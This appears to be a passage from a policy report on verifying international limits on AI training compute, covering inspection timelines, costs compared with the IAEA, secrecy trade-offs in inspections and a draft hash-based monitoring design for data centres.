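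Challenge inspections may also be too slow. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) notes that the body enforcing the Chemical Weapons Convention can launch one within 12 hours of notification. That is quick enough for a cluster of 1,000 chips, but a cluster of 100,000 could start and finish a run of 10^24 FLOP before the inspectors set out. Even after a quick inspection, the response may be slow or weak. In 2021 the same body found Syria in breach and suspended its privileges, but Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger action in the UN Security Council.

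Chemical inspection resembles the nuclear system of ranking materials by danger more closely than most AI proposals do. According to Wasil and colleagues, it sorts chemicals into three schedules by threat, and the intensity and length of inspections vary with the risk. For AI, they describe periodic visits, permanent on-site inspectors and challenge inspections, but don't say which sites should get which. They think many verification methods need little further development. Governments already use satellite images, customs records and financial intelligence, and some people already have the expertise to inspect data centres, although there are no agreed standards for them to check. Chips that track their own location or report forbidden use need more research.

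Scher and Thiergart put rough times on the methods, assuming that governments strongly want an agreement:

| Method | Time needed, as estimated in November 2024 |
|---|---|
| Register chips, and count them in data centres | Less than 1 year |
| Watch everything that enters or leaves a data centre | Less than 2 years |
| Recognise approved work from signs such as power draw | Less than 2 years |
| Add a secure processor to existing chips | 1–3 years |
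| Locate chips by how fast they answer distant servers | 2–4 years |
| Make new chips with stronger security and replace the old ones | 2–5 years |

Inspectors would start with visits to check a random sample of the chips on a register. If a state could move and use chips between visits, they would add cameras and guards at the perimeter. Those measures show where the chips are, which is easier than showing what they are used for.

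To check how chips are being used, inspectors could first examine the code for an approved task and record the chips' power draw while it runs. Afterwards they would monitor only the power draw and ask questions if it changed. A state could try to disguise training by slowing it down. In Scher and Thiergart's example, chips run at 40% of capacity when training but 20% when answering users, so a disguised run would take 58 days instead of 29. That would give inspectors more time, but a determined government could probably tolerate the delay.

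### What the inspections would cost

Baker estimated in 2023 that the direct costs of inspecting AI chips would be less than ten times those of the IAEA's inspections, and possibly about the same. He compared them in three ways:

| Measure | IAEA | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections a year | 2,900 | 100–1,000 large data centres to visit, fewer with advanced AI chips |
| Items examined a year | About 165,000, including seals | 58,000–580,000 |
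| Production lost to inspections | 0.002% of world output | 0.006% of world output |

Several of Baker's assumptions were deliberately pessimistic. He supposed that the world had 2.5 billion AI chips, far more than existed, and that checking one chip put a hundred out of use for a day. He was more optimistic in assuming that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips a whole year, and that inspectors could verify a chip factory's output without interrupting production. He called the approximations extremely rough and said nobody should treat the results as robust predictions.

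The assumption about violations is now the most outdated. Ten thousand H100s running for a year at 4 × 10^14 operations a second would perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, more than a hundred times MIRI's limit. If inspectors instead had to notice 1,000 missing chips within a month, out of an illustrative world stock of 10 million, the rule for sampling plutonium cans gives 10,000,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/1,000)), or about 23,000 chips a month for a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. That is 276,000 a year, less than twice the IAEA's number of items, so Baker's conclusion still holds if inspectors only have to confirm that chips are present.

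If people had to watch the chips all the time, keeping one inspector on duty day and night at each of 100 sites would take about seven and a half times as many days as IAEA inspectors spent in the field in 2021. At 500 sites, it would take about 38 times as many. Continuous monitoring is therefore practical only if instruments do most of it.

Baker did not count the instruments as an inspection cost. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, so 100,000 H100s for one data centre would cost about $3.1 billion. If monitoring equipment added 1% to that, it would cost $31 million, nearly half of the IAEA's safeguards budget in 1993.

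Staff could be harder to find than money. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors don't need an engineer's skills to count chips, but they probably do to decide whether a strange pattern of activity is a banned training run.

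### Does better inspection give away more secrets?

More frequent and thorough checks would also show inspectors more of what a data centre does. The same building may be used to serve customers, train commercial models and do work for an intelligence agency. Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, thinks this exposure could prevent an agreement even if the verification technology works.

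Daley's example is the attempt to ban all nuclear tests in 1963. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides needed on-site inspections. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept and how much spying it feared, rather than seismology. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

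For AI, he imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every large training run in advance. To check a declaration, inspectors might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can gather computing power and which sites do military work. Even a series of bare confirmations that a laboratory had kept to the rules might show how often it runs experiments, especially if an AI system compared them with satellite images and job advertisements.

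Daley describes a loop that starts when a government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see. The restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand stricter checks, which make the spying problem worse. Better analysis technology helps inspectors catch cheats but also infer secrets, so it can make agreement harder.

The argument is convincing for inspections that collect a lot of information and rely on the inspectors' discretion. It is weaker if a system can answer one question while revealing almost nothing else, a property Daley calls "filterability". The inspected state would also have to be able to check what the system had collected, kept and passed on. Daley thinks no one has shown that this can be done against a hostile government.

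*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes adding verification equipment to existing data centres. Devices on the network cables record the traffic between servers and compute a hash of it, which is a short code that would change if anyone altered the record. The inspecting country receives only the hashes, while the data centre's owner keeps the records.

Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the matching records. An isolated set of computers on the site confirms that the records fit the hashes, then gives an answer in a form both sides agreed on beforehand, such as whether the work was permitted. The confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. Each country relies on simple security devices it made itself, so neither has to trust the other's chips.

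Under the design, sensors and guards would continuously watch who enters, what equipment they touch, how the cables run, and whether the servers give off suspicious radio or sound signals. Inspectors would only occasionally check a random sample of the monitoring equipment and its seals.

Random checks of this kind could be timely as well as private. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a run of 10^24 FLOP uses about 1% of the monthly capacity of a cluster of 100,000 H100s. A system that examined one randomly chosen piece of work every three hours would make 240 checks a month and have a 90% chance of examining part of the run, even if the state spread it over the whole month. If the state used the entire cluster for seven hours, at least two checks would fall within the run. This assumes that the devices record all the traffic, and that the system examines each record immediately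 and always recognises banned work.

Those are large assumptions for a design that exists only as a working draft, version 0.2. Its author invites experts to find mistakes before anyone tries to break the design in a laboratory, and admits that the analysis of possible attacks is underdeveloped. An accidental fault could look like cheating, and a cheater could claim that a mismatch was accidental, so the two sides would need an agreed way to investigate mismatches. The author wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but these figures are targets rather than estimates.

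The design answers the part of Daley's objection about the contents of a data centre's work, but it does less to hide patterns over time. The hashes hide what each record contains, but unless the devices send them at a constant rate, their number might still show when a site is busy. Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable and would have the two sides measure it. He proposes that governments, laboratories and chip makers jointly test what such systems detect, what they reveal and how soon they give warning, before negotiators commit to a position. Similar work for the later nuclear test ban treaty took scientists two decades, and he thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing.
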